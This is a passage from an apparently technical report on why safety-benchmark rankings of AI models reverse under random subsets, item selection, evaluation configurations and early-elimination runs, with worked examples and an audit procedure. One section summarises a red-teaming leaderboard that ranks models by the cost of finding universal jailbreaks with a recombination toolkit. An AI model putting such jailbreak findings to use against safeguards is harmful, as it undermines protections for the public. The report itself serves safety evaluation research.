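It's also unclear how much the filter improves on random selection when a benchmark is large and has many agents. On Terminal-Bench, which had 101 agents, both had an average ρ of 0.98. The filter helped more on CoreBench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, where it kept about 14 tasks and had a ρ of 0.90, compared with 0.78 for random selection.

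### Wrong scores in the right order

The two studies are compatible. Both found that score predictions get worse when the new models differ from the old ones, but only Ndzomga measured the order. Predicted scores can be far off and still put the models in the right order. The regression rule in the earlier example predicts scores of 65% and 63% for two new models that pass 80% and 76% of the sample. Both predictions may be far too low, but the better model still ranks higher.

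The ranking is wrong when the evaluator compares those predictions with older models' scores on the full benchmark. An older model with a true score of 70% would rank ahead of both new ones. The evaluator can avoid this by comparing old and new models on the same kept items.

Ndzomga's correlations also come from agents of widely varying ability, so they are weak evidence of how well a subset orders the strongest ones, the group whose scores Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate. Neither study measured how often a subset reverses the order of two new models that score one or two points apart.

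### How items stop separating models

An item that was informative about older models can become nearly useless once most models pass it. Take two new models with abilities of θ = 1.5 and θ = 2, in a benchmark where the average older model had θ = 0. All items have a discrimination of *a* = 2. The last column gives the number of shared items needed to reduce the chance of a wrong order to 5%, assuming a large supply of such items and unrelated failures:

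| Item difficulty | Average older model passes | Weaker new model passes | Stronger new model passes | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 98% | about 200 |
| 2 | 2% | 27% | 50% | about 23 |

The mid-range filter would keep the easier items and drop the harder ones, even though the harder ones separate the new models far better. Dropping them was still the right choice at the time. In Ndzomga's tests, keeping only the hardest tasks gave an average ρ of 0.64, the worst of any method, because nearly every agent failed them.

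If one ability determines every result, this ageing causes only chance reversals, which more items would correct. But the dropped items can test a second ability that the older models lacked. Suppose a benchmark has 300 easy items, 400 medium ones and 300 hard ones that nearly every older model failed. Two new models, A and B, both pass 99% of the easy items. A passes 92% of the medium items and 60% of the hard ones, while B passes 94% and 40%. On the whole benchmark, A leads by 84.5% to 79.3%. An evaluator who keeps only the medium items will see B ahead by two points, which is a systematic reversal.

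Safety scores can also cluster near the top of the scale. Spagliardi and colleagues found high scores on Anthropic Red Team, so a filter for medium pass rates would probably leave few of its items.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether saturated items are still useful, counting an item as saturated once the three strongest models from the previous half-year all solve it. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of correct solutions to these items, then used the comparisons to predict each new model's ability on harder items. Across 16 models, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assigned every new model the older models' average ability.

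The way a model solves an easy task can be informative even when its score is not. But this method also depends on older models. It underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models of early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units of θ, and hiding the models' reasoning from the judge removed only about half of the error.

Some evidence suggests that item difficulties are stable. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics items from 35 models, then re-estimated it after adding as many as five more. The order of the items barely changed, with a τ of 0.997 after adding two weaker models. However, the new estimates still included the original 35 models, so a few additions were unlikely to change them much. A stronger test would estimate the difficulties separately from old and new models and compare the two sets.

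### Tests on later models

Li and colleagues came closer to testing this. They calibrated the items of the science benchmark ARC on 2,998 models released before May 2024, then used adaptive testing on 322 later ones. The average error in reconstructed accuracy rose from 3.2–3.4 points to 4.4–4.5, and the error in estimated ability rose from 0.084–0.117 to 0.126–0.162. These increases are moderate, but an extra point of error matters a lot when two models are one point apart, unless it affects both equally.

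Some newer methods rely less on old results. Ling and colleagues' BestRand needs only a few probe models. Its score error was 21.8% lower than that of competing methods when the new models differed in score range, family or release date. *Scales++* (2025) chooses items by the kinds of thinking they require, without using past models' answers. Its average error was 3.2% with 0.25% of the items on a large leaderboard. Neither method prevents items from becoming too easy.

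Other tests choose whole benchmarks instead of individual items. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) predicted the scores of 27 models, each from the results of models released before it and a few of its own scores. The median error was 4.8 points when five of the model's scores were revealed and 2.6 when ten were. These figures understate the prediction error because they count each revealed score as a prediction with no error. For a model with 30 scores, revealing ten makes a third of the errors zero.

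The method made better predictions for the newest third of models when it learned from the middle third than when it learned from the oldest. This supports adding recent models to the calibration group, even if the evaluator already has many old ones.

They also measured order, though not on later models. The predicted scores put 83.8% of pairs in the right order, and 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart. These figures suggest that only about 56% of pairs less than five points apart were in the right order, but this estimate is rough because both figures are medians over benchmarks.

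In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) chose benchmarks using older models, then predicted later models' scores on the rest. Smola's recommended rule, which picks benchmarks that correlate strongly with the ones left out, was at or near the top on three collections of results. But the test measured success relative to the older models' average, so a selection got some credit just for predicting the improvement shared by all the new models, which doesn't help rank them against each other. When Smola used the new models' own average instead, a simpler rule lost its lead on one collection.

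Smola says it is still an open question how quickly a selection goes out of date. *Are We Testing Too Much?* recommends testing shortened benchmarks on newly released models and updating the benchmarks when they no longer separate those models well.

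## What makes safety rankings especially easy to reverse?

A subset of any benchmark can go out of date. Safety benchmarks have other weaknesses too, most visibly that many models now pass nearly every item on some of them.

### Scores crowd near the top

AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, an entry in a Stanford database of item-level results, marks that benchmark as saturated. In Spagliardi and colleagues' data, 67 of 77 models score above 95%. With 1,000 items, only 50 different scores are possible above 95%, so some of these models must be exactly tied. Even if the 67 scores were evenly spaced across those five percentage points, about 36% of the 2,211 pairs would be near ties.

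Some safety benchmarks are less crowded. On HarmBench, 19 of the 77 models scored between 95% and 100%, while no model scored above 95% on AIR-Bench, SafetyBench or the biology part of WMDP.

When scores are this high, very few items decide the order. Suppose model C fails 10 of 1,000 items and model D fails 15 different ones. A random subset of 100 contains, on average, only two or three of the 25 items on which they differ. C comes out ahead in about half of such subsets, D comes out ahead in a quarter, and they tie in a quarter. Reducing the chance of a wrong order to 5% takes about 730 of the 1,000 items.

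The format of the questions can also push models' scores closer together. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* gave five frontier models the same items from BBQ, a test of social bias, in two formats. With multiple-choice answers, the models were safe on 83% of items on average, and their scores spanned 8.4 points. With open-ended answers, the average rose to 99.2% and the scores spanned less than 2.5 points. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU fell by 9.2 points after the same change, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that open answers are graded more leniently. An evaluator who switched BBQ to open answers would need far more items to rank these models, and might reasonably decide not to rank them at all.

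### Serious failures can be rare

Model C's ten failures are easy to miss altogether. The chance that a random 100 of the 1,000 items contains none of them is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.35.

Reducing that chance to 5% takes 258 items.

The usual error bars don't show the problem. If C passes all 100 items, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of zero, so the reported interval is 100% to 100%. But at the 95% level, 100 passes out of 100 are compatible with as many as 28 failures on the full benchmark.

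This matters more when some failures are much worse than others. Suppose C's ten failures are detailed instructions for weapons and D's 15 are mild insults. If every failure counts equally, C ranks as safer on the full benchmark, by 99.0% to 98.5%. If the evaluator counts a weapons failure as five insults, C has 50 penalty points and D has 15, so D ranks as safer. A random subset of 100 items would reverse this weighted order about 28% of the time, nearly always because it included none of the weapons items that C fails.

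Few benchmarks use weights like these. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 rely mainly or entirely on the share of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

Choosing items by how much information they carry can make rare failures even harder to find, because an item that nearly every model passes carries little information. Spagliardi and colleagues discarded items whose results varied very little between models, which, given how many models they compared, meant only items where every model had the same result. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed such items, along with unanswered ones, which cut their suite from 5,255 items to 5,067.

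Removing unanimous items can't change the order of the models that agreed on them, but it can change the order of later ones. Suppose every calibration model passes 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and the evaluator keeps only items from the other 700. A new model passes 90% of the 700 and 80% of the 300. Its rival passes 88% of the 700 and all of the 300. The rival is safer on the full benchmark, by 91.6% to 87.0%, but the kept items systematically reverse the order, putting the new model two points ahead.

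A reasonable guess is that the discarded items include the gravest ones. Developers presumably train hardest against the requests that could do the most harm, so nearly every model refuses them.

### Suites that reward opposite behaviour

Many safety rankings combine tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with tests of whether it answers harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced such an index in December 2026, made from four public evaluations and one of the company's own. AIMS's *XSTest* describes a single benchmark that tests both, using 450 prompts that pair harmless requests with unsafe lookalikes.

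Suppose a strict model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while a permissive model refuses 90% and answers 92%. The strict model leads by 8 points on harmful requests and trails by 12 on harmless ones, so it ranks first only if more than 60% of the items are harmful requests, since 12/(8 + 12) = 0.6.

The covariance condition from the section on the choice of items applies here too, but the conflict comes from the design of the test. The negative correlations in the eight-benchmark study suggest that models that are good at one half of a mixed suite tend to be bad at the other, so the order of many pairs of models flips when the share of harmful requests passes a certain point.

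The share can change without anyone deciding to change it:

- **By chance.** If half of a 450-item benchmark is harmful, the share in a random 50-item subset will usually fall anywhere between 37% and 63%.
- **By adding a similar benchmark.** With one harmful-request test and one harmless-request test, the permissive model leads by 91% to 89%. After the evaluator adds a second harmful-request test on which both models score as they did on the first, the strict model leads by 92.0% to 90.7%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a plain average gives extra weight to any behaviour that several benchmarks measure.
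- **By selecting informative items.** If nearly every model refuses the harmful requests, the selection keeps mostly harmless requests and favours permissive models.

Only the first of these is a chance reversal. The order of strict and permissive models also depends on how much the evaluator cares about each kind of mistake, which can't be determined by adding test items.

*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that the ranking of six frontier models reversed completely from one benchmark to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, it estimates that a combined safety score would have a reliability of 0.000, meaning that it would not reflect consistent differences between the models. But with only six models and four benchmarks, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.752, so a fairly reliable combined score can't be ruled out. The study also attributes 19.3% of the variation in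 its results to the choice of benchmark. This is limited evidence that rankings reverse, because a benchmark that is harder for every model changes the scores without changing the order.

### An average is not an attacker's price

A safety score is an average over prompts written in advance. An attacker can keep trying different prompts and needs only one method that works, so the models with the best averages aren't always the hardest to break.

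Suppose a benchmark applies each of 100 styles of attack to ten harmful requests. Model E fails 20 of the 1,000 items, each in a different style. Model F fails nine, all in the same style. F has the better score, 99.1% to 98.0%, but anyone who finds that style can get F to comply with nine of the ten requests. A random subset of 100 items contains one item in that style on average, so it would usually show either one isolated failure by F or none.

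*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, instead ranks models by how much effort an attacker needs. FAR.AI built a toolkit that recombines parts of known jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's safeguards) and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four frontier models. It calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical or cyber attacks. A model's score is the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak for it with the toolkit.

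Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across all domains and $24 for cyber attacks alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. The costs of breaking the most and least expensive models therefore differ by a factor of at least 240, while scores on a saturated benchmark fall within a few points of each other.

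The leaderboard can't order the two strongest models, because it has only a lower limit on the price for each. The prices are for a low-effort attacker using this toolkit, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, so the order might be different for a more skilled attacker.

The order of two models can also reverse when a test allows more attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt, for 54 models. On chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures don't settle which model would be safer after 50 attempts, unless each model has the same independent chance of complying on every attempt. Suppose one model always complies with the same 5% of requests and never with the rest, while another has an independent 2%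 chance of complying on every attempt at any request. The second is safer after one attempt, but after 50 attempts at each request it has complied with 64% of them, and the first still with 5%.

The industry group MLCommons grades a system's baseline safety, then tests it again under known jailbreak attacks. It calls the drop the resilience gap. Ranking by this gap alone would be a mistake, because a system that falls from 70% to 65% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 98% to 90% but is less safe in both tests.

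Ranking two models by average score can therefore give a different order from ranking them by how hard they are to break, even when the evaluator uses every item. A shortened benchmark that reproduces the averages perfectly will have the same mismatch.

### The same test in 48 configurations

The full-benchmark ranking can also change even when the items and models stay the same. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. The decision to refuse changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts. Much of this is output noise, which averages out over repeated runs. Changes in opposite directions also partly cancel in the score.

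Some technical choices, such as which prompts a server processes together, hardly affect safety rankings. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* tested whether this choice changes a model's refusals. The safety label appeared to change in 0.51% of cases, but after checking 63 candidates, the researchers judged that only 17 were real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of 0.16%. That is enough to reorder only the closest pairs on a benchmark where many models have similar scores.

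Larger choices, such as the wording of the prompt, can reorder models whose scores are further apart. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three open-weight models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B) on a fixed set of 292 to 295 items from each of five benchmarks. It varied the prompt template, the sampling temperature, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the scoring method. Answers were scored either by reading the model's written answer or by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. The valid combinations gave 48 configurations for four of the benchmarks and 12 for the fifth.

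For two models, let *N*₊ be the number of configurations in which the first scores higher and *N*₋ the number in which the second does. The study's measure of disagreement is

min(*N*₊, *N*₋) / (number of configurations).

It is 0 if neither model overtakes the other and 0.5 if they lead equally often. The table gives the value for the least stable of the three pairs on each benchmark. The "core" columns leave out the template that asks for step-by-step reasoning and the highest temperature, which are both less standard for these benchmarks.

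| Benchmark | What it tests | Disagreement, all configurations | Orders seen (of 6) | Disagreement, core | Orders seen, core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.479 | 5 | 0.407 | 4 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.438 | 4 | 0.407 | 3 |
| ToxiGen | Recognizing implicit hate | 0.354 | 5 | 0.444 | 4 |
| XSTest | Needless refusal | 0.292 | 6 | 0.333 | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 0.250 | 3 | 0.000 | 2 |

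On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any order of the three models by choosing the configuration. Averaged over all 48 configurations, Mistral scored 85.1%, Qwen 80.3% and Yi 76.1%, so even a nine-point difference in averages didn't prevent reversals. On CrowS-Pairs, no pair of models reversed order within the core configurations.

Part of the instability comes from mixing scoring methods that measure different things. All 12 configurations gave the same order on TruthfulQA when scored with answer probabilities alone, but the disagreement was still 0.361 with written answers alone. The disagreement measure ignores the size of a lead, so being ahead by one item in 295 counts as much as being ahead by 50. For two models that are truly equal, the disagreement would be close to 0.5, so a high value may just indicate a near tie. The results come from small models, and none of the five benchmarks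 tests resistance to jailbreaks.

Li and colleagues drew three random subsets, each containing 80% of their TruthfulQA items, and ranked the models on each subset in four configurations. Within each configuration, the order was the same on all three subsets, apart from one tie. For these models, removing a fifth of the items changed the ranking less than changing the configuration did.

Comparing scores published by different laboratories is even riskier. The researchers ran Qwen through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings, and its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ.

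### Saving money without changing the order

Evaluators also change the configuration to save money. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested three such changes on three models at the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. The changes were using larger batches, compressing the models to 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and keeping between 75% and about 12.5% of the test items. The items were 2,000 from BBQ and 1,998 from BBQ-V, a version with images.

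The accuracy figures give the same order under every kind of saving. On BBQ, the order was always Gemma 4 12B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Qwen3-VL 30B:

| BBQ accuracy | Gemma | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 91.80% | 88.90% | 87.20% |
| Larger batches | 91.60% | 88.70% | 87.15% |
| 8-bit | 91.95% | 88.75% | 87.30% |
| 4-bit | 84.75% | 84.45% | 83.00% |
| Half the items (average of five subsets) | 93.08% | 88.58% | 87.32% |
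| Smallest subsets (average of five) | 94.11% | 89.19% | 88.31% |

With 4-bit compression, Gemma's lead over Qwen2.5 fell from 2.9 points to 0.3. Gemma lost 14.4 points on questions that contain enough information to answer, and Qwen2.5 lost 9.1 on questions that don't. The compressed Gemma therefore very probably trails on the answerable half of the test and leads on the other half, so a subset with slightly more answerable questions could reverse the order.

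The models kept their order on accuracy but not on reasoning quality, which a language model graded from 1 to 100 for each answer. On BBQ-V, Qwen3 led Gemma in reasoning quality by 85.16 to 82.76 on the full test, but Gemma led by 83.56 to 82.58 after 4-bit compression.

The order also depended on the benchmark. Qwen2.5 was ahead of Qwen3 on BBQ, but Qwen3 led on BBQ-V, 92.19% to 88.74%.

On BBQ's smallest subsets, Qwen2.5 had an average bias score of 6.31 and Qwen3 had 6.56, where lower is better. The standard deviations of these scores across the five subsets were 0.22 and 0.33, so ranking the models on a single small subset could easily put them in the wrong order. El Kady and colleagues found that results varied more between the smallest subsets than between the half-size ones in all 18 of their comparisons.

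Ordinary sampling error would produce this pattern. Cutting the subset from 1,000 of the 2,000 items to 250 should multiply the standard deviation by about 2.6. For BBQ accuracy, the standard deviation grew somewhat more, by a factor of 3.3 for Gemma and 3.6 for Qwen3, but five overlapping subsets give only a rough estimate. So the extra variation in small subsets is probably due to chance, unlike the effects of 4-bit compression, which more items would not undo.

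### What the full ranking can settle

The full-benchmark ranking is still the right standard for checking whether a shorter test gives the same order in the same configuration, but it is a much weaker standard for deciding which model is safer. If two evaluators each ran every XSTest item in a randomly chosen configuration, they would disagree about the order of the least stable pair of models up to 42% of the time. By comparison, a random 100-item subset misorders the earlier pair, with scores of 95% and 93%, about 19% of the time.

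When a run on a subset of test items reverses two models, the mistake is more serious if their order on the full set is reliable. If that order also changes with the prompt template, the evaluator gains little by running more items to reproduce it, and should probably call the pair a tie. The reversal is a real error if one model leads by a wide margin in every reasonable configuration.

A reversal caused by the configuration also behaves like a systematic one, because running more items with the same template won't correct it.

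Even a stable ranking can be a poor guide to harm. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how common each kind of request is in real use. Systems with similar benchmark scores could differ tenfold in estimated risk, so ranking them by score did little to identify which would do less damage.

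## How does early elimination hide a reversal, and how can an evaluator find it?

A model eliminated early has no scores on later items. If those items would have put it ahead, the finished run contains no evidence of the mistake, and the evaluator can find it only by running more tests.

### A four-model run on a sorted benchmark

Take the earlier benchmark of 500 direct requests and 500 role-play items, with its models A and B, and add two more models:

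| Model | Direct requests | Role-play | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 92% | 85% | 88.5% |
| C | 95% | 74% | 84.5% |
| A | 98% | 70% | 84.0% |
| D | 88% | 60% | 74.0% |

The benchmark file lists all the direct requests first. An evaluator runs successive halving in file order with a budget of 1,600 calls, which gives each model 200 items in round one and each of the two survivors 400 more.

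If every model performs at its usual rate, the first-round scores are 98% for A, 95% for C, 92% for B and 88% for D, so B and D drop out. In round two, the evaluator tests A and C on the other 300 direct requests and the first 100 role-play items. A finishes with 93.3% and C with 91.5%. A therefore ranks as the safest model in this run, although it ranks third of the four on the full benchmark.

B, the safest model, is never tested on role-play items. A scores only 70 out of 100 on them, but C does nearly as badly, so the items seem to be hard.

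Shuffling the items before the run removes the bias and leaves only chance errors. B then drops out only if two less safe models happen to beat it in the first round. The table assumes that the models' failures are unrelated within each category:

| Items each in round one | Chance of dropping B, sorted items | Chance of dropping B, shuffled items |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 89% | 2% |
| 400 | 96% | 0.1% |

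A larger first round makes the error more certain on the sorted benchmark and nearly eliminates it on the shuffled one.

An evaluator can easily run only the start of a sorted benchmark by accident. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the option for shortening a run takes a number of items or a range of positions, such as 10 or 10-20, according to the command reference, UK AISI's *inspect eval*. An evaluator who sets a limit of 200 on a sorted file without shuffling it would get the first 200 items, which could all be of one kind. The reference also documents a shuffle option that accepts a random seed, so the evaluator can give every model the same random order.

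### Correcting for item difficulty

The correction by Zouhar and colleagues, described in the first section, deals with part of this problem. It assumes that the score of model *m* on item *x* is

r<sub>xm</sub> = q<sub>m</sub> + d<sub>x</sub> + noise,

where *q* is the model's quality and *d* is how easy the item is. They fit *q* and *d* to the observed scores and fill each missing cell with *q* + *d* before averaging.

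They tested this on the translation campaigns, using Successive Rejects and several item orders. The figures are Kendall's τ with the full ranking, weighted towards the top places:

| Item order | Plain averages | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.949 | 0.950 |
| Easiest first | 0.749 | 0.912 |
| Hardest first | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| Hardest first, allowing for cost | 0.930 | 0.956 |

Plain averages have the largest error when the easy items come first, probably because the averages of models eliminated early still reflect their high scores on those items. The correction removes most of that error.

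But the correction can't save B. All the models in a round have taken the same items, so item difficulty cancels out of the comparison and the same models drop out. The correction matters only for comparing models that stopped at different points, and there it assumes that a hard item is equally hard for everyone. For A and B, the sorted run leaves this table:

| | Direct requests | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
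| Model A | 98% | 70% |
| Model B | 92% | not run |

A scores 28 points lower on role-play than on direct requests. The correction predicts the same drop for B, so it fills the empty cell with 64%. B's average is then 78%, six points behind A, the same gap as on direct requests. B's true role-play score is 85%, which would put its average 4.5 points ahead of A's.

Statisticians call the missing part an interaction. In this example the interaction is (98 − 70) − (92 − 85) = 21 points, but the additive formula assumes it is zero. An evaluator needs all four cells to measure it, and elimination left one empty. The formula fits any three cells perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence that the interaction is zero.

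In the four-model run, the correction even makes B's place worse:

| Model | Plain average | Corrected score | True place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.3% | 93.3% | 3 |
| B | 92.0% | 87.9% | 1 |
| C | 91.5% | 91.5% | 2 |
| D | 88.0% | 83.9% | 4 |

B ranks second on the plain averages because it took only easy items. The correction removes that advantage and moves B to third. An IRT model with a single ability has the same limitation.

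### Protecting one model from elimination

One safeguard is to keep a chosen model in the run regardless of its early scores. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this while improving an agent's harness, meaning the instructions, tools and control flow around a language model. The method makes several edited versions of the current harness, tests them on shared batches of tasks, and drops a fixed number after each stage. The current harness is tested on every batch and can't be dropped. An edited version replaces it only if it scores strictly higher at the end.

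This limits how much worse the returned harness can be than the current one. If the error in any score after stage *r* is at most ε<sub>r</sub>, the returned harness can be worse than the current one by at most twice the final stage's ε<sub>r</sub>. It can be worse than the best candidate by up to twice the sum of all the ε<sub>r</sub>, because the method might drop the best edited version at any stage.

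In a test with 12 candidate harnesses and 160 tasks, the elimination method cost 40% as much as full testing and chose a harness that scored 65.3%, compared with 65.7% for the best candidate. Spending 60% of the full cost did not improve the result.

Protection doesn't correct a biased mix of tasks. Each batch combines randomly chosen validation tasks with training tasks that the method may already have used to edit the harness. Liu and colleagues give an example in which one version leads by *d* on validation tasks but trails by 1 (the maximum) on training tasks. If a share α of the batch is validation tasks, its expected lead is

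αd − (1 − α),

which is negative whenever *d* is less than (1 − α)/α. The worse version then wins even if every score is exact, so repeating the tasks doesn't help. In their main experiments about half of each batch was validation tasks, so a version that trails by more on training tasks than it leads by on validation tasks would be expected to lose.

An evaluator deciding whether to replace a model already in use could protect that model in the same way. Suppose that model is B and the benchmark is still sorted. Keeping B in round two takes 400 more calls. B still trails A after 600 items, by 90.8% to 93.3%, because 500 of them are direct requests. But B leads A by 85 to 70 on the 100 role-play items, so the evaluator can now see that the order depends on the mix of direct requests and role-play.

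### Confidence sets for ranks

Halving drops half the models each round, even when the scores don't show which half is worse. A confidence set for a model's rank gives the range of places consistent with the data, which shows how precisely the scores determine that rank.

Neuhof and Benjamini build these ranges by counting significant paired comparisons, as described in the section on random subsets. For a 95% range, they allow a 2.5% chance of error in each direction and use Holm's correction for multiple tests. With three rivals, the smallest p-value must be below 2.5%/3, the next below 2.5%/2 and the largest below 2.5%. The procedure stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold.

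Here are the ranges for the four models after 200 items, if each model performs at its usual rate:

| Model | True place | Range from shuffled items | Range from sorted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1–3 | 2–4 |
| C | 2 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| A | 3 | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3–4 |

The shuffled results justify dropping D but not a second model. The sorted results give ranges for A and B that exclude their true places. Confidence sets account only for chance errors, so an evaluator who trusted the sorted ranges would be confident that B was not the safest model.

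Each of these ranges has its own 5% chance of error, which suits an evaluator interested in one model. Someone publishing the whole list needs simultaneous ranges, which have a chosen probability of all being correct. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) derives them from Tukey's test, a standard method for comparing every pair in a group. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) notes that a Holm-based method can become impractical for a long list, because the number of tests grows with the square of the number of candidates.

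The ranges can be wide even with good data. *csranks* (2024), which describes software for computing them, ranks wealthy countries by school mathematics scores, and the United Kingdom's range runs from 7th to 23rd. Places in the middle of the list are the least certain, while the simultaneous ranges for Mexico and Chile contain only two places each.

An evaluator can also report uncertainty by listing every complete order that the data allow. *Uncertainty in Ranking* (2021) proves that if there is a 95% probability that every model's score interval contains its true score, the set of orders compatible with those intervals contains the true order at least 95% of the time. The shuffled ranges above allow six of the 24 possible orders, all with D last.

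A common shortcut is to resample the items many times and record how each model's rank varies, but this fails when models are tied. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) reports simulations in which the ranges from ordinary resampling contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them. The ranges from paired tests contained the true ranks at least 98% of the time in both cases.

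In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) deal with ties by drawing fewer items in each resample. They drew 268 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified at a time. The two leaders each had an 80% range of first to sixth place, and 13 of the 173 models belonged in the top group. The winning score was also inflated, because choosing the highest score favours a model that was lucky on those tasks. They estimate that the leaders' score should be 78.3% instead of 79.2%. This 0.9-point correction is larger than seven of the 13 improvements in the top score during 2025.

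### A checking procedure

The following steps limit both kinds of reversal in a run with early elimination. Most of them need no extra calls.

1. Put the items in one shared random order, stratified by harm category. The evaluator shuffles each category separately, then divides the items into blocks that contain every category in its benchmark proportion. The user guide to the *irace package* recommends such blocks when candidates do well on different kinds of test, and completes a whole block before dropping anyone. Without blocks, a random first round of 50 items has about a 35% chance of missing a category that makes up 20 of the 1,000 items. This step costs nothing.

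2. Compare models item by item on the items they share. With one shared list, the shorter run is always part of the longer one, which Zouhar and colleagues prove is the best possible overlap under their additive formula. This step is also free.

3. Report unresolved pairs as ties or rank ranges. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) counts a pair as resolved only if the interval for their difference excludes zero. An evaluator who considers small gaps unimportant can require more, as Neuhof and Benjamini do when they test whether a gap exceeds two points. Reporting a range is free, but keeping unresolved models in the run isn't. In the shuffled example, taking A, B and C into round two costs 400 more calls than taking two models.

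4. Run each dropped model on a random sample of later items, and compare it with the winner on the same items. This fills in part of what elimination left empty. The cost is the sample size times the number of dropped models, plus any sampled items that the winner hasn't taken. If the run used a chosen subset of the benchmark, the sample should come from the items outside it.

5. Compare any chosen subset with random subsets of the same size, as Zheng and Yang did, using stored results for older models. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, show why this baseline matters. They chose whole datasets instead of single items, and five well-chosen datasets out of 112 gave a ρ of 0.95 for models that classify time series. For recommender systems, their selection methods were hardly better than chance. The comparison needs no new calls if stored results exist.

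6. Make a table of scores by category and model, and look for pairs that change places between categories. This is free once the audit in step 4 has filled the table.

7. Score in full any pair on which a decision depends. This costs every item that the two models haven't yet taken, and it settles their order on the benchmark.

For step 6, the *irace package* guide recommends Kendall's W, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well several rankings agree. But W for all the models can hide a crossing among the top ones. The four models have a W of 0.6 across the two categories, which suggests moderate agreement, but this comes entirely from D being last in both. Among A, B and C, W is 0. It's therefore better to look at the table, or to compute W only for the models that could plausibly win.

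### One budget

Suppose the benchmark in the earlier halving run, with 16 models, 1,000 items and 3,200 calls, is half direct requests and half role-play. The run ends with two finalists, each tested on 750 items. It drops the other 14 models, eight of them after only 50 items.

The finalists first take the remaining 250 items, which also completes their full scores. The evaluator then draws the audit sample from those 250 items. Because these items didn't influence which models dropped out or which one won, the comparison avoids the winner's luck that Xu and colleagues measured.

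The size of the audit depends on how large a crossing it has to find. Suppose a dropped model leads the winner by *g* on role-play, and the two disagree on 36% of role-play items, as A and B do. The variance per item is 0.36 − g². A false alarm leads only to more testing, so a lenient 10% false-positive rate is reasonable. For an 80% chance of detecting the lead, the evaluator needs about

n₀ = 4.5(0.36 − g²)/g²

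items from an endless supply. Allowing for the 500 role-play items in the benchmark reduces this to 500n₀/(n₀ + 499).

| Dropped model's lead on role-play | Role-play items in the audit |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 34 |
| 15 points | 60 |
| 10 points | 120 |
| 5 points | 282 |

To find leads of 15 points, the evaluator gives each dropped model 60 role-play items and, in case the crossing goes the other way, 60 direct requests. If the audit flags one model from the first round, the whole plan costs:

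| Step | Calls |
|---|---|
| Halving on a shared, stratified order | 3,200 |
| Last 250 items for both finalists | 500 |
| 120 audit items for each of the 14 dropped models | 1,680 |
| Full scoring of one flagged model | 830 |
| Total | 6,210 |

The checks nearly double the number of calls that halving requires, but this is still only 39% of the 16,000 calls needed to score every model in full.

The evaluator scores each flagged model in full because it may lead the winner on role-play but trail by more on direct requests, and so be less safe overall. If every dropped model were exactly as safe as the winner in both categories, about three of the 28 comparisons (two per dropped model) would be false alarms. Most dropped models are less safe than the winner, so there should usually be fewer. Even with three flagged models, the total is 7,870 calls, just under half the number needed to score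 every model in full.

The audit can also find a model that was dropped through bad luck. If a dropped model is really four points safer than the winner, and the two disagree about as often as B and C do, it will lead on the 120 audit items about five times in six. The evaluator should therefore flag any dropped model that leads overall on those items, even if neither category shows a clear crossing.

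Sampling doesn't work well for small categories. If only 20 of the 1,000 items ask for help with weapons, a proportional audit of 120 items would include two or three of them. An evaluator can instead run all 20 on every dropped model, which takes at most 280 calls and is worth doing if those failures matter most.
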